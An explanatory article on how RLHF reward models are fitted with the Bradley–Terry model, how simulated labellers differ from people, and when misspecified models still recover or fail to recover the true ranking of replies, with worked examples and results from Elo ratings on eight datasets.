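# Misspecified reward models and the recovery of true rankings from real human feedback

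## How reward models are fitted, and why simulated feedback suits them

A reward model is a function that gives a numerical score to a piece of behaviour, such as a chatbot's reply or a few seconds of a robot's movement. Developers use one when they cannot write a formula for what they want but people can recognise it. They show people two pieces of behaviour at a time, ask which is better, and fit the function to the answers. Then they train an AI system to produce behaviour that scores highly. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and it is best known for turning language models into assistants.

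Fitting a reward model requires an assumption about how people's answers depend on the scores. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula in which the chance that someone picks A over B depends only on the gap between the two scores. Real people do not follow it exactly, and researchers disagree about how that affects the ranking the reward model learns. Some argue that the model still learns the right order, some that small errors in the formula can make the ranking wrong, and some that people's answers contain no single right order. Much of the experimental evidence cannot settle the disagreement because the answers came from computer programs written to follow the formula, or something close to it, rather than from people.

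### Comparisons, scores and the log loss

The modern version of the method comes from Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. Contractors watched pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, of a simulated robot or an Atari game. They marked one clip as better, or both as equally good, or the pair as impossible to compare. The researchers dropped the incomparable pairs and counted a tie as half a vote for each clip. An answer took three to five seconds, and a whole experiment took between thirty minutes and five hours of human time. In language-model work the two items are replies to the same prompt, and the reward model scores the prompt and reply together, which lets it score replies to prompts that no labeller has seen. (A labeller here is the person or program that says which of two items is better.)

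Write r(A) for the score of item A. Under the Bradley–Terry model,

P(A over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

The function σ turns a gap of zero into a probability of one half and a large positive gap into a probability close to one. For clips, r(A) is the partial return, the sum of the rewards at each moment of the clip. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) traces the formula to Ernst Zermelo in 1929 and to Bradley and Terry in 1952. The Elo rating system used in chess is closely related. One justification, given in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023), assumes that a person perceives the value of each item with some random disturbance and picks whichever looks better. If the disturbances follow the Gumbel distribution, which has a bell-like curve, the result is exactly the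 formula above, while other distributions give other formulas.

Take three replies, A, B and C, with rewards 2, 1 and 0. The model gives A over B a probability of σ(1) = 0.73, B over C the same 0.73, and A over C σ(2) = 0.88. In odds, that is 2.7 to 1, 2.7 to 1 and 7.4 to 1, and 7.4 is 2.7 times 2.7. The multiplication is compulsory: once the first two probabilities are in place, the third has no freedom left. Three pairs, but only two free numbers. With n items there are n(n−1)/2 pairs and n−1 free numbers, so a set of 100 items has 4,950 pair probabilities and the model has 99 numbers with which to match them. (It is n−1 rather than n because adding the same constant to every reward changes no gap, and so no prediction.)

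Researchers fit the scores by finding the function r that makes the recorded answers as probable as possible. In practice they minimise the log loss, the sum over all answers of −log σ(r(winner) − r(loser)). With the rewards above, an answer of "A over B" adds 0.31 to the loss and the reverse adds 1.31. An answer of "C over A", which has a low probability under the model, adds 2.13. If labellers pick A over B 73% of the time, the average loss for that pair is lowest when A's score is 1 higher than B's, so the amount of disagreement among the answers determines how far apart the two scores are placed.

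Even the 2017 work modified the formula. Under the plain version, the labeller's error rate falls towards zero as the gap in reward grows. Christiano and colleagues instead assumed a 10% chance that the labeller answers at random, because people keep making slips however obvious the right answer is.

### Labellers made of code

Human answers are slow to collect, cost money, and vary from one session to the next. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that this may be why so many studies test new methods on simulated feedback. A simulated labeller is a program that answers comparisons from a known reward function. A further reason to use one, and the more important one here, is that the researcher can check the result against that function.

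The simplest kind is the oracle, which always picks the item with the higher reward. Christiano and colleagues ran one alongside their contractors, using the reward already built into each game or robot task. A second kind draws its answers at random with the Bradley–Terry probabilities. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, a benchmark for this line of research, added some scripted human failings. Their general formula multiplies the gap by a "rationality" constant β, so that β = 0 gives coin flips and a very large β gives the oracle. The benchmark changes one thing about the oracle at a time:

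| Labeller | How it answers | Setting |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | Always picks the higher total reward | β → ∞ |
| Random | Draws the answer from the Bradley–Terry formula | β = 1 |
| Short-sighted | Gives less weight to earlier moments of the clip | each step back counts 0.9 times as much |
| Mistaken | Picks the higher reward, then flips the answer now and then | flips 10% of answers |
| Skipping | Declines to answer when both clips earn too little | a minimum reward |
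| Tying | Calls it a draw when the two totals are close | a minimum gap |

Lee and colleagues tested two well-known learning methods on these labellers. Both did fairly well with the oracle and with skipped or tied answers, but often did badly with the random and mistaken labellers, whose labels could be wrong. On a hard task with a four-legged walker, ties and skips gave better results than the oracle.

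It is unclear how well these scripts represent people. In *Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions*, Lindner and El-Assady (2022) called B-Pref a promising step but noted that it contains no human data and that none of its simulations draws on research into cognitive biases. The link to human behaviour can be so loose that the same term describes opposite scripts. A "myopic" labeller in B-Pref gives more weight to the end of a clip, whereas the one tested in *Leveraging Human Feedback for Semantically-Relevant Skill Discovery* (2026) gives it less.

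Recent papers still use simulated feedback. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics*, built thirty artificial users, each with a known set of weights on three features of movement, such as posture and steadiness of gait. They then used the five B-Pref error types to alter 16% or 28% of the labels, and left real human preferences to future work. *MAVRL* (2026) is a partial exception to the usual set-up, in which the simulated labellers match the fitted model, since its tests include labellers far noisier than the model assumes (β = 0.01 against an assumed β = 5). This mismatch is large, but β scales all the reward gaps by the same factor, so a wrong β does not change the order implied by the answers. It mainly raises the number of answers needed to detect that order.

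Simulated labellers in this sense are different from the language models now often used as judges in place of people. Such a model has no reward function that anyone can inspect, so it raises many of the same problems as a human judge. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the evidence on this synthetic preference data as mixed, because academic studies find that it performs about as well as human data, but the leading laboratories still guard their human data as a competitive advantage.

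### Three ways for the model to be wrong

A reward model is misspecified when no setting of its parameters reproduces the probabilities of people's answers. More data does not fix this, because fitting can only choose among those settings. Misspecification has three possible sources.

The choice formula, the rule that turns scores into answer probabilities, can be wrong even when the labeller's ranking is right. Suppose a labeller knows the right order of A, B and C and gets every comparison right 90% of the time. The odds are then 9 to 1 for each pair. But if the odds are 9 to 1 for A over B and for B over C, the Bradley–Terry model requires odds of 81 to 1 for A over C, so no set of scores fits all three pairs.

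The model can also be wrong about what people judge. The standard way to fit a reward model to clip comparisons assumes that people compare partial returns, the total reward in each clip. They may instead judge something else, such as how good the decisions were given the situation. The choice formula is then applied to the wrong quantity, even if the formula itself is perfect. B-Pref's short-sighted labeller is a scripted example, which gives less weight to rewards earlier in a clip. It values 10 points earned ten steps before the end of a clip at about 3.5, so it prefers a clip that earns 5 points on its last step, even though the first clip has the higher total.

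The remaining source is the reward class, the set of scoring functions the fitting procedure can choose from. If people like a robot to walk at medium speed, and the class contains only functions that rise or fall steadily with speed, no function in the class ranks medium speed highest. Kaufmann and colleagues note this risk for linear reward functions, which depend on someone picking good features in advance. Most recent work uses neural networks instead.

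An ordinary simulation automatically removes every source of misspecification on this list except the reward class. The program adds up the rewards in each clip and draws its answer from the Bradley–Terry formula, so the assumptions about what the labeller judges and how it chooses are both correct by construction. (The oracle fits the formula only in the limit, because no finite gap in reward gives a probability of exactly one, but it always ranks the clips correctly.) B-Pref's errors reintroduce some misspecification, in a form and an amount that the researchers chose. The reward class seldom causes difficulty in practice, because benchmark rewards tend to be simple. Those in Christiano and colleagues' eight robot tasks were quadratic functions of features such as distances and speeds, which a neural network can learn easily.

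Theoretical work often makes the same kind of assumption about labellers. Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026), in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, prove that their method's solutions always include the human's own reward function if the human's ratings contain no noise and the reward class contains that function. They also tried the method on human participants. *Learning a Ranking from Human Feedback in Log-Concave Random Utility Models* (2026) examines how many answers are needed to recover a ranking when labellers perceive each item's value with random, log-concave noise. These results are useful, but they leave open what happens when labellers don't satisfy the assumptions.

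Simulated feedback also has a known true order, which real feedback lacks. This is the ranking that the reward model is meant to recover, and in a simulation it is the ranking by the labeller's reward function. Lee and colleagues can therefore report how much true reward a trained system earns as a share of what it would have earned by training on the true reward directly. Human feedback comes with no known true reward for this comparison. When Christiano and colleagues taught a simulated robot to do a backflip, for which no reward function existed, they had to judge the result by looking at it. On the standard tasks, they scored even the human-trained systems by the benchmark's own reward, and on some tasks these systems did better than systems trained on that reward. Their explanation was that human feedback may be better shaped for learning. If so, the contractors' ranking of clips differed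 from the benchmark's, and anyone who claims to recover the true order has to specify which ranking they mean.

### Strong and weak stochastic transitivity

A wrong model can still give the right order, as the labeller with a flat 10% error rate shows. Two conditions on the answer probabilities help describe how severe the misspecification is. Both assume that A beats B at least half the time and B beats C at least half the time.

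Suppose A beats B at least half the time, and B beats C at least half the time. Strong stochastic transitivity requires A to beat C at least as often as the larger of those two probabilities. This means a higher-ranked item does at least as well as a lower-ranked one against every opponent. The Bradley–Terry model always satisfies this, because the score gap between A and C is the sum of the gaps between A and B and between B and C, so it is at least as large as either. Fang and colleagues note that the same holds for a wide family of models built on score gaps. Weak stochastic transitivity requires only that A beat C at least half the time.

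| A over B | B over C | A over C | Bradley–Terry? | Strong? | Weak? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.88 | yes | yes | yes |
| 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.75 | no | yes | yes |
| 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.55 | no | no | yes |
| 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.30 | no | no | no |

In the second row, people distinguish A from C less sharply than the formula predicts, but A still does better against C than B does. In the third row, A wins a majority against both B and C but does worse against C than B does. Answers like these could arise if A and C differ so much in kind that people find them hard to compare. The last row is a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors, so no ranking agrees with all three majorities.

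### What fitting finds when the model is wrong

The log loss always has something to minimise, so the procedure returns scores whether or not the model is right. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, work out which scores these are. Their answer uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how badly one set of probabilities stands in for another. If people pick A over B with probability p and the model predicts q, the divergence for that pair is

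p·ln(p/q) + (1 − p)·ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

The divergence is zero when q equals p and grows quickly when the model is confident but people are divided. In the third row of the table, where people pick A over C 55% of the time, a prediction of 0.88 has a divergence of 0.34, while a prediction of 0.68 has a divergence of only 0.04. Pukdee and colleagues prove that the expected log loss equals a constant plus a positive multiple of the average divergence over pairs, with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the data. Fitting therefore finds the Bradley–Terry model closest to people's actual answer probabilities, but which model is closest depends on which comparisons were collected.

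If people follow the Bradley–Terry model, the weights make no difference in the long run, because one set of scores brings every divergence to zero. If they don't, the weights can decide the order. In the third row, if labellers see all three pairs equally often, the best-fitting scores are about 0.77, 0.39 and 0 for A, B and C. The predicted probabilities (0.60, 0.60 and 0.68) all differ noticeably from the true ones, but the order agrees with the majorities. If labellers with the same preferences see A against B only a fifth as often as the other pairs, the best fit puts B above A and predicts that B wins 57% of their meetings, though A actually wins 73%.

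For a given prompt, the win ratio of reply y over reply y′ is the frequency of records in which y beats y′ divided by the frequency of records in which y′ beats y. Pukdee and colleagues show that the Bradley–Terry model can match people's answer probabilities if and only if some function h gives each reply one positive number such that the win ratio equals h(y)/h(y′) for every pair in the data. In the worked case with rewards 2, 1 and 0, those numbers are 7.4, 2.7 and 1.

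The condition holds automatically when the winning and losing replies in each record are drawn independently from two separate pools. A reply's score is then the logarithm of how many times more common it is among winners than among losers. A developer who generates "good" and "bad" replies with two separate systems gets this independence by design. Editing the losing reply to make the winning one breaks it, and Pukdee and colleagues give this as a case in which the Bradley–Terry model may be misspecified. They add that independence may be difficult to check in real preference data, where each reply is a long text.

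The researchers tested the theory on artificial data with sixteen items, using some labellers who followed the Bradley–Terry model and others altered to depart from it. As the number of comparisons rose from 128 to 131,072, the typical error in the altered labellers' scores, relative to the closest Bradley–Terry model, fell from about 0.25 to 0.07. The average error in the predicted probabilities fell only from 0.10 to 0.07 with these labellers, compared with a fall from 0.07 to 0.03 with the unaltered ones. The scores therefore approach those of the closest model, as the theorem predicts, but some prediction error remains however much data is added. Because the researchers built the altered answers to have the same closest model as the originals, this experiment could not show how often a wrong model changes the order of the items.

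Even when the model is correctly specified, two further quantities determine how much data it needs to recover the true order. The first is the margin, the gap between the true scores of two items. The fitted model ranks a pair correctly if its error in estimating the gap is smaller than the gap itself, so a rough fit is enough for well-separated items but not for near-ties. When Pukdee and colleagues replaced their true scores with evenly spaced ones in the same order, accuracy rose, most of all with few comparisons and on the closest pairs.

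The other quantity is connectivity, which measures how well the comparisons link the items. If labellers only ever compare A with B and C with D, A cannot be ranked against C, however much data they provide. Weak links slow learning, and the bound on the estimation error is inversely proportional to the connectivity. In the experiments, low connectivity reliably went with poor accuracy, but high connectivity did not guarantee good accuracy.

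Pukdee and colleagues then trained reward models on 10,000 comparisons from each of four public preference datasets and tested them all on one of the four, UltraFeedback. The models trained on two safety-oriented datasets, HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, ranked 74% and 75% of test pairs correctly. SHP had the smallest margins but by far the best connectivity to the test questions, and its model reached 78%. UltraFeedback's own training data had the largest margins and good connectivity, and its model reached 82%. These results fit the theory, although four datasets are a small sample. Also, the researchers had relabelled the test set using another reward model, so the percentages measure agreement with that model rather than with people.

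## The view that the true order survives a wrong model

Developers use a reward model mainly to tell better replies from worse ones. Its probabilities can be wrong as long as the better reply gets the higher score, and there are good reasons to think it usually does. If labellers compare every pair of items equally often, the fitted scores are in the right order under much weaker conditions than the Bradley–Terry model, and on real data simple ratings often predict results as well as more elaborate ones. The order can still be wrong when some items are compared mostly with strong items and others mostly with weak ones, and more data of the same kind does not correct it.

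### Order consistency

*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) gives the fullest statement of this view for language models. A retitled version, *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment* (2025), was an oral presentation at the machine-learning conference ICLR. Sun and colleagues assume that every reply has a fixed true reward, which labellers perceive imperfectly. They take the true order to be the ranking by that reward.

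On this view, a reward model needs only order consistency, which means that a reply with a higher true reward than another also gets a higher learned score. Equivalently, the learned score is a strictly increasing function of the true reward. If three replies have true rewards of 2, 1 and 0, learned scores of 50, 3 and −8 are order consistent, although they imply very different probabilities that one reply is preferred to another. A developer who generates many replies and keeps the one with the highest score (best-of-N sampling) will keep the same reply whether they use the true rewards or the learned scores. Training methods that also use the size of the gaps between scores may need more than the correct order.

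In place of the Bradley–Terry formula, Sun and colleagues assume only that labellers make fewer mistakes when the gap in true reward is larger. If the gap is Δ, the labeller picks the better reply with probability ξ(Δ), where ξ can be any increasing function with values between 0.5 and 1. The Bradley–Terry model is the special case where ξ is σ, and the Thurstone model is the special case where ξ is the cumulative normal curve. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023) note in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* that the two models' fits are usually very similar in practice, so the choice between them rarely matters. Sun and colleagues' assumption excludes some plausible labellers, such as one who is reliable on most large gaps but often prefers a long, confident reply to a much better short one.

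The formal result is their Proposition 9. Suppose that the learned ranking agrees with the labels on at least a share 1 − δε of comparisons, where δ is between 0 and 1 and ε is below 3/20. Then, for all but a share δ of the gaps, the learned ranking has the true order with probability at least

(1 − ε)ξ² + ε(1 − ξ)².

Suppose also that ξ is at least √(ε² − 3ε + 1) + ε on all but a fraction κ of the pairs. Then the model puts at least 1 − 4ε − κ − δ of all pairs in the true order. The proof starts with Markov's inequality, which implies that if the average disagreement is at most δε, disagreement can reach ε on at most a fraction δ of the gaps. On the remaining gaps, the model rarely disagrees with the labellers, who are themselves rarely wrong.

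The first bound is lower than it needs to be. A model can misorder a pair only if the label is wrong or the model disagrees with the label, so it orders the pair correctly with probability at least ξ − ε. With ξ = 0.9 and ε = 0.05, this gives 0.85, compared with 0.77 from the proposition.

The more serious difficulty is that the conditions are hard to meet. Because δ is below 1 and ε below 0.15, the model must agree with the labels more than 85% of the time. But no fixed ranking can agree with fresh labels more often than the labels are correct. If the ranking has a pair in the true order, it agrees with each new label on that pair with probability ξ, and if it has the pair reversed, with probability 1 − ξ, which is never larger. Sun and colleagues give an example in which a single language model writes both replies to a prompt, their true rewards follow a normal distribution, and the labeller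 is right with probability σ(βΔ). The share of correct labels depends on how much the replies vary in quality and how discerning the labeller is:

| β² × variance of the rewards | Labels that are correct |
|---|---|
| 1 | 67.5% |
| 2 | 72.5% |
| 4 | 77.8% |
| 10 | 84.3% |

Every figure is below 85%, so the proposition covers none of these cases. The guarantee is also weak where the proposition does apply, since even if κ is zero, it exceeds one half only when the model agrees with more than 98.4% of the labels.

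The calculation of the limit on agreement also gives a better argument for the same conclusion. The true order is more likely than its reverse to agree with the labels on every pair, so it achieves the highest possible agreement, whether that is 95% or 67%. If labellers order a pair correctly with probability ξ, reversing it lowers the expected agreement on that pair by 2ξ − 1, for example from 70% to 30% when ξ is 0.7. A model that comes close to the highest possible agreement must therefore have most of the clear-cut pairs right. However, nobody knows the highest possible agreement for human labels, and the argument applies only to pairs that labellers compare.

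Sun and colleagues relied on order consistency to build a reward model without the Bradley–Terry formula. They split each comparison into two examples, one winner and one loser, and trained an ordinary classifier to predict from a single reply whether it had won. They used the classifier's log-odds as the score. They compared this method with the Bradley–Terry model by best-of-500 sampling, in more than 12,000 runs with six language models and two prompt datasets. The classifier generally found better replies, and its performance dropped less when labels were noisy, but the Bradley–Terry model did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong.

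These runs are weak evidence about human feedback. An existing reward model supplied the labels, and the researchers added errors using the formula σ(βΔ), with error rates from 5% to 38%. The choice formula was therefore correct up to a constant factor, so the experiments tested noise rather than misspecification. However, the classifier found good replies without any model of how the two scores combine, by estimating how often a reply wins against the replies it happens to be compared with.

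### Why equal comparison recovers the order

An item's average win rate is the share of comparisons it wins when it is compared with every other item equally often. Tang, Wang and Jin (2025) prove in *Is Elo Rating Reliable?* that Bradley–Terry scores rank items by average win rate if all pairs are compared equally often and data is unlimited. This holds even if the Bradley–Terry model is wrong.

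The proof is short. Write P(i,j) for the probability that labellers pick item i over item j, q(i,j) for the share of comparisons that involve this pair, and s(i) for the fitted score of item i. At the minimum of the expected log loss, a small change in any one score makes no difference to the loss, so its derivative is zero. For item i this gives

Σ q(i,j) · [P(i,j) − σ(s(i) − s(j))] = 0,

where the sum runs over all the other items j. In other words, the fitted model predicts the correct total number of wins for each item, although it may be wrong about each separate opponent.

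If all pairs are equally common, q(i,j) is the same everywhere and cancels, leaving

Σ P(i,j) = Σ σ(s(i) − s(j)).

We add one half to each side, as if the item had also played itself and won half the time. The right-hand side becomes f(s(i)), where f(x) is the sum of σ(x − s(j)) over all items, including i. Since f is the same for every item and increases with x, an item with more expected wins must have a higher score.

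Hamilton and colleagues also discuss the fact that, given who met whom and how often, the Bradley–Terry fit uses only each item's total wins. If A beat B, B beat C and C beat A, reversing all three results leaves every total unchanged, so the fitted scores stay the same. Because the fit ignores which opponents an item beat, it is insensitive to many departures from the formula. But this also means that the value of a win against a given opponent has to come from the formula.

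Under strong stochastic transitivity, a higher-ranked item does at least as well as a lower-ranked one against every opponent, so its average win rate is at least as high. If the true order means this ranking by the labellers' own choice probabilities, comparing every pair equally often recovers it, apart from exact ties. Heckel, Shah and colleagues (2016) point out in *Active Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons and when Parametric Assumptions Don't Help* that the average win rate gives the intended order under the Bradley–Terry model, the Thurstone model and strong stochastic transitivity in general. The result therefore holds for the earlier labeller with a flat 10% error rate, even though no Bradley–Terry scores can reproduce that labeller's answers.

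Heckel and colleagues also show that assuming a formula for the win probabilities saves little data. Without this assumption, their method compares each item with randomly chosen opponents, counts its wins, and settles its position once the count is clearly above or below those of its neighbours. They prove that knowing the correct formula, Bradley–Terry or another of its kind, reduces the number of comparisons by at most a logarithmic factor, provided that no probability is too close to zero or one. This supports ranking by wins when the researcher can choose the opponents at random.

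The guarantee covers the order of the scores but not the size of the gaps between them. In *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, Kallus (2025) warns that a wrong link function, the curve that turns score gaps into probabilities, can bias the inferred rewards and misalign the trained system. In the experiments in *Sign-SZPO* (2025), most of the methods compared did significantly worse when they assumed the logistic function σ but the real link function was a straight line.

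The theorem does not guarantee the majority order under weak stochastic transitivity alone. Suppose that labellers prefer A to B 55% of the time, A to C 55% of the time, and B to C 95% of the time. A wins a majority against both of the others. But the average win rates are 0.55 for A, 0.70 for B and 0.25 for C, so the Bradley–Terry fit ranks B first, even with unlimited data and every pair compared equally often. This ranking is a mistake if the best option is the one that wins a majority against each of the others, but not if it is the one most likely to beat a random opponent.

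Equal comparison is a stricter condition than the proof needs. Tang and colleagues' formal version requires only that the two items in each comparison be drawn independently, so that q(i,j) = q(i) × q(j), and some items can be far more common than others. The scores then rank items by their win rate against opponents drawn in those proportions. Under strong stochastic transitivity this is still the true order, because the higher-ranked of two items does at least as well against any opponent.

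Without strong transitivity, the ranking can depend on the mix of opponents. In the earlier case, A beats B 73% of the time, B beats C 73% of the time and A beats C only 55% of the time. If C makes up more than 56% of the items drawn, B gets the highest score because it beats C more often than A does.

### Elo ratings on eight real datasets

Tang and colleagues also tested how a wrong model performs on real results, using Elo ratings, the system used in chess. After each game, Elo raises the winner's rating and lowers the loser's by an amount that grows with how unexpected the result was. Each update is a small step to reduce the log loss of a Bradley–Terry model, so Elo fits that model one game at a time.

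They first tested whether the Bradley–Terry model held for eight datasets. Seven came from games and sports, and the eighth contained 1.49 million human votes between pairs of 129 language models on the website Chatbot Arena. For most datasets, they randomly split the results in half and fitted scores to one half. They then fitted a Bradley–Terry model to the other half, with and without the two players' earlier scores as extra inputs. If the model is right, each player's single score already contains everything useful, so the extra inputs should improve the fit only by chance. They used a likelihood-ratio test to check whether the improvement was larger than chance would explain.

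The tests rejected the Bradley–Terry model on all eight datasets. The probability of so large an improvement by chance was 0.001 for the language-model votes and below 0.0001 for every other dataset. The language-model result depended on the choice of extra inputs. The test did not reject the model with the first choice, so Tang and colleagues used a different pair that can represent rock-paper-scissors patterns. A further test, with running Elo ratings as the extra inputs, rejected the model on those votes with a probability below one in ten billion. With so many votes, though, a test can detect a departure from the model that is too small to matter.

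They then measured how well several systems predicted each result from the ones before it. Elo2k gives each player several numbers instead of one and can represent cycles. The pair-by-pair method records a separate win rate for every pair of players. The last three columns give the average log loss, where lower is better and always predicting a 50% chance gives 0.693.

| Dataset | Players | Games per player | Elo | Elo2k | Pair by pair |
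|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renju | 5,000 | 50 | 0.604 | 0.611 | 0.669 |
| Chess | 185,000 | 125 | 0.639 | 0.639 | – |
| Tennis | 7,000 | 53 | 0.624 | 0.637 | 0.682 |
| Scrabble | 15,000 | 201 | 0.673 | 0.679 | 0.689 |
| StarCraft | 22,000 | 39 | 0.571 | 0.583 | 0.675 |
| Go | 426,000 | 60 | 0.644 | 0.637 | – |
| Language models | 129 | 23,157 | 0.661 | 0.661 | 0.662 |
| Hearthstone (deck types) | 27 | 4,626 | 0.690 | 0.685 | 0.685 |

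Elo2k clearly beat Elo only on Go and Hearthstone. Tang and colleagues also tried Glicko and TrueSkill, two systems related to Elo that give each player one skill score and a measure of uncertainty about it. On seven of the eight datasets, all but Hearthstone, a system with a single skill score per player had the lowest loss.

The amount of data for each player explains this. Tang and colleagues split a system's total loss into two parts. The misspecification error is the loss from the best fixed version of the model, chosen with all the results in hand. The online-learning loss, which they call regret, is the extra loss from having to learn the ratings as the games arrive. A richer model has a smaller misspecification error but a larger online-learning loss, because it has more parameters to learn.

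They show that Elo's online-learning loss per game is at most a constant times √(N/T), where N is the number of players and T the number of games. This bound holds even if the Bradley–Terry model is false and the players' strengths change over time, because the log loss is a convex function of the ratings, so small downhill steps cannot get stuck in a poor solution. Elo2k's loss function is not convex, and it has no such general guarantee. The pair-by-pair method has to learn N(N−1)/2 win rates, most of them for pairs that have rarely or never met.

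Simulations supported this account. Tang and colleagues generated 100,000 games from probabilities that obeyed strong or weak stochastic transitivity but not the Bradley–Terry model. Elo predicted better than the richer systems when there were 1,000 players, who each played few games, but the richer systems could overtake it when there were 100. On the real datasets, the richer systems typically did poorly when each player had played fewer than about 2,000 games. When the researchers let strengths drift and matched players with similar ratings, Elo still did reasonably well but Elo2k did much worse.

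Good prediction is only indirect evidence about ranking. In the simulations, where the true probabilities were known, Tang and colleagues also counted how often each system identified the wrong favourite in a pair. This error rate closely followed the prediction loss, so Elo usually identified the right favourite when data was sparse. With dense data, the richer systems could do better on this measure too.

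Elo2k brought no improvement on the language-model votes, even though they are plentiful. The best version of Elo2k chosen in hindsight fitted them hardly better than the best Bradley–Terry model. The votes therefore seem to depart from the Bradley–Terry formula, but only slightly, at least in the ways that Elo2k can represent. This is encouraging for leaderboards of language models, but it is weaker evidence about reward models, which score single replies. A chatbot's win rate is an average over thousands of conversations, which may smooth out irregularities that matter a good deal when a labeller compares two particular replies.

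Reward modelling also has far sparser data. According to Sun and colleagues, there are usually N/2 comparisons for N replies, so each reply appears once. By Tang and colleagues' reasoning, this favours a simple model, since a richer one would have to learn even more from the same few comparisons. But a reward model learns scores as a function of the text rather than separately for each reply, so one comparison also affects the scores of similar replies. The number of comparisons per reply therefore understates how much information the model has about each one.

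### Four items in the wrong order

The real datasets rarely satisfy the condition under which Bradley–Terry scores are guaranteed to give the right order. Tang and colleagues found that players tend to meet opponents of similar strength. The correlation between opponents' ratings was 0.57 in Scrabble, 0.40 in chess and 0.37 in the language-model votes, whereas it would be about zero if opponents were paired independently.

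A small example shows what can go wrong. Let the true order of four items be A, B, C, D, and let labellers choose the row item over the column item with these probabilities:

| | Against A | Against B | Against C | Against D | Average win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| B | 0.45 | – | 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.63 |
| C | 0.40 | 0.45 | – | 0.60 | 0.48 |
| D | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.40 | – | 0.18 |

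The values in every column fall from top to bottom, counting an item against itself as 0.50, so strong stochastic transitivity holds. The labellers also satisfy Sun and colleagues' assumption. The whole table can be reproduced if the items have true rewards of 4, 3, 2 and 0, and a labeller is right with probability 0.55, 0.60, 0.90 or 0.95 when the gap is 1, 2, 3 or 4. The labellers make fewer errors on larger gaps, and the Bradley–Terry model is wrong only in the shape of its curve.

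Now suppose that labellers compare only A with C, C with D, and B with D. Set D's score to zero. C beats D 60% of the time, so its score is ln(0.60/0.40) = 0.41. A also beats C 60% of the time, so its score is 0.81. B beats D 90% of the time, so its score is ln(0.90/0.10) = 2.20. The model fits all three observed pairs exactly, but it ranks B above A. Given the gap of 1.39, it predicts that B beats A 80% of the time, but B actually wins only 45%.

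The mistake comes from adding log-odds along a chain. The model estimates A's chance of beating D at 69% from two modest wins, A over C and C over D. The true figure is 95%, but A is never compared with D, so no data contradicts the estimate. B is compared with D directly, so the model's estimate fully reflects its 90% win rate.

More data does not help, because the model already reproduces the true probability for every pair in its training data. The usual check on new comparisons does not help either. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends judging a reward model by its accuracy on held-out pairs, its calibration and its effect on later behaviour, rather than by its raw scores. If the held-out comparisons come from the same three pairs, this model has perfect calibration and the highest accuracy possible. When the three pairs are equally common, Sun and colleagues'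 classifier also wrongly ranks B first, because A wins 60% of its comparisons, B 90%, C 50% and D 25%.

When labellers compare all six pairs equally often, the fitted scores are about 1.85, 1.61, 1.11 and 0, in the true order, as the theorem requires. Even if labellers do compare the three missing pairs, B still ranks above A when those pairs appear less than about 40% as often as the original three. Pukdee and colleagues describe the same dependence on the mix of comparisons when they show that fitting finds the closest Bradley–Terry model on the pairs in the data.

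Tang and colleagues give a similar example with five players, in which only four of the ten pairs play each other. The win probabilities satisfy strong stochastic transitivity, but the fitted scores put the second and third players in the wrong order. The model gives the third player about a 98% chance of beating the second, although the true chance is 40%.

They also drew 10,000 random games from this example and used Chatbot Arena's procedure to calculate confidence intervals by bootstrapping, which means refitting the scores to many random resamples of the games. The interval was 0.72 to 1.17 for the second player and 4.18 to 4.68 for the third, so a reader would have concluded with confidence that the wrong player was stronger. Bootstrapping measures how much the scores would vary with another sample of the same kind, so it cannot reveal a mistake that every such sample shares.

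### How developers choose the pairs

The most common way to collect comparisons nearly meets the theorem's condition. A language model writes two replies to the same prompt, and a labeller compares them. Because the two replies to any one prompt are generated independently, strong stochastic transitivity is enough to recover the right order, at least if the data is unlimited and each reply has its own score. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023) stress in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* that the fitted reward still depends on which language model wrote the replies. This dependence affects only the sizes of the gaps between rewards under strong transitivity, but it can change the order under weaker conditions, as the case with many copies of C illustrated.

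A developer can easily depart from this scheme by collecting comparisons in rounds, first between replies from an early version of a model and later between replies from an improved version. The draws are independent within each round but not in the combined data, because replies are mostly compared with others of similar quality, much as chess players mostly face opponents of similar strength. The scores then depend on a few comparisons that link the two groups and on the Bradley–Terry formula to place both groups on one scale.

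One way to avoid depending on the mix of pairs is to stop giving each reply a single score. Munos and colleagues train a model that takes both replies as input and predicts which one people prefer. In principle, its prediction for a pair doesn't depend on how often that pair appeared, and it can represent cycles. Tang and colleagues' results suggest a drawback, since their pair-by-pair method predicted worst wherever data was sparse. The comparison is loose, because their method used a table of win rates, which can't generalise to new pairs as a neural network that processes text can.

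Sparse comparison creates a problem even when the Bradley–Terry model is correct. *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs* (2026) reviews the conditions under which every score approaches its true value as the number of items n grows. If the pairs are chosen at random, each item needs a number of opponents on the order of log n, and less regular patterns of comparison remain hard to analyse. A reply that appears in a single comparison has far fewer opponents than this, so its score depends on the network treating it like other replies that have been compared with other opponents. The theorem is then weaker, because the first-order condition applies to the network's shared parameters. The model can be expected to predict the right number of wins only for groups of replies that the network can tell apart, not for each separate reply.

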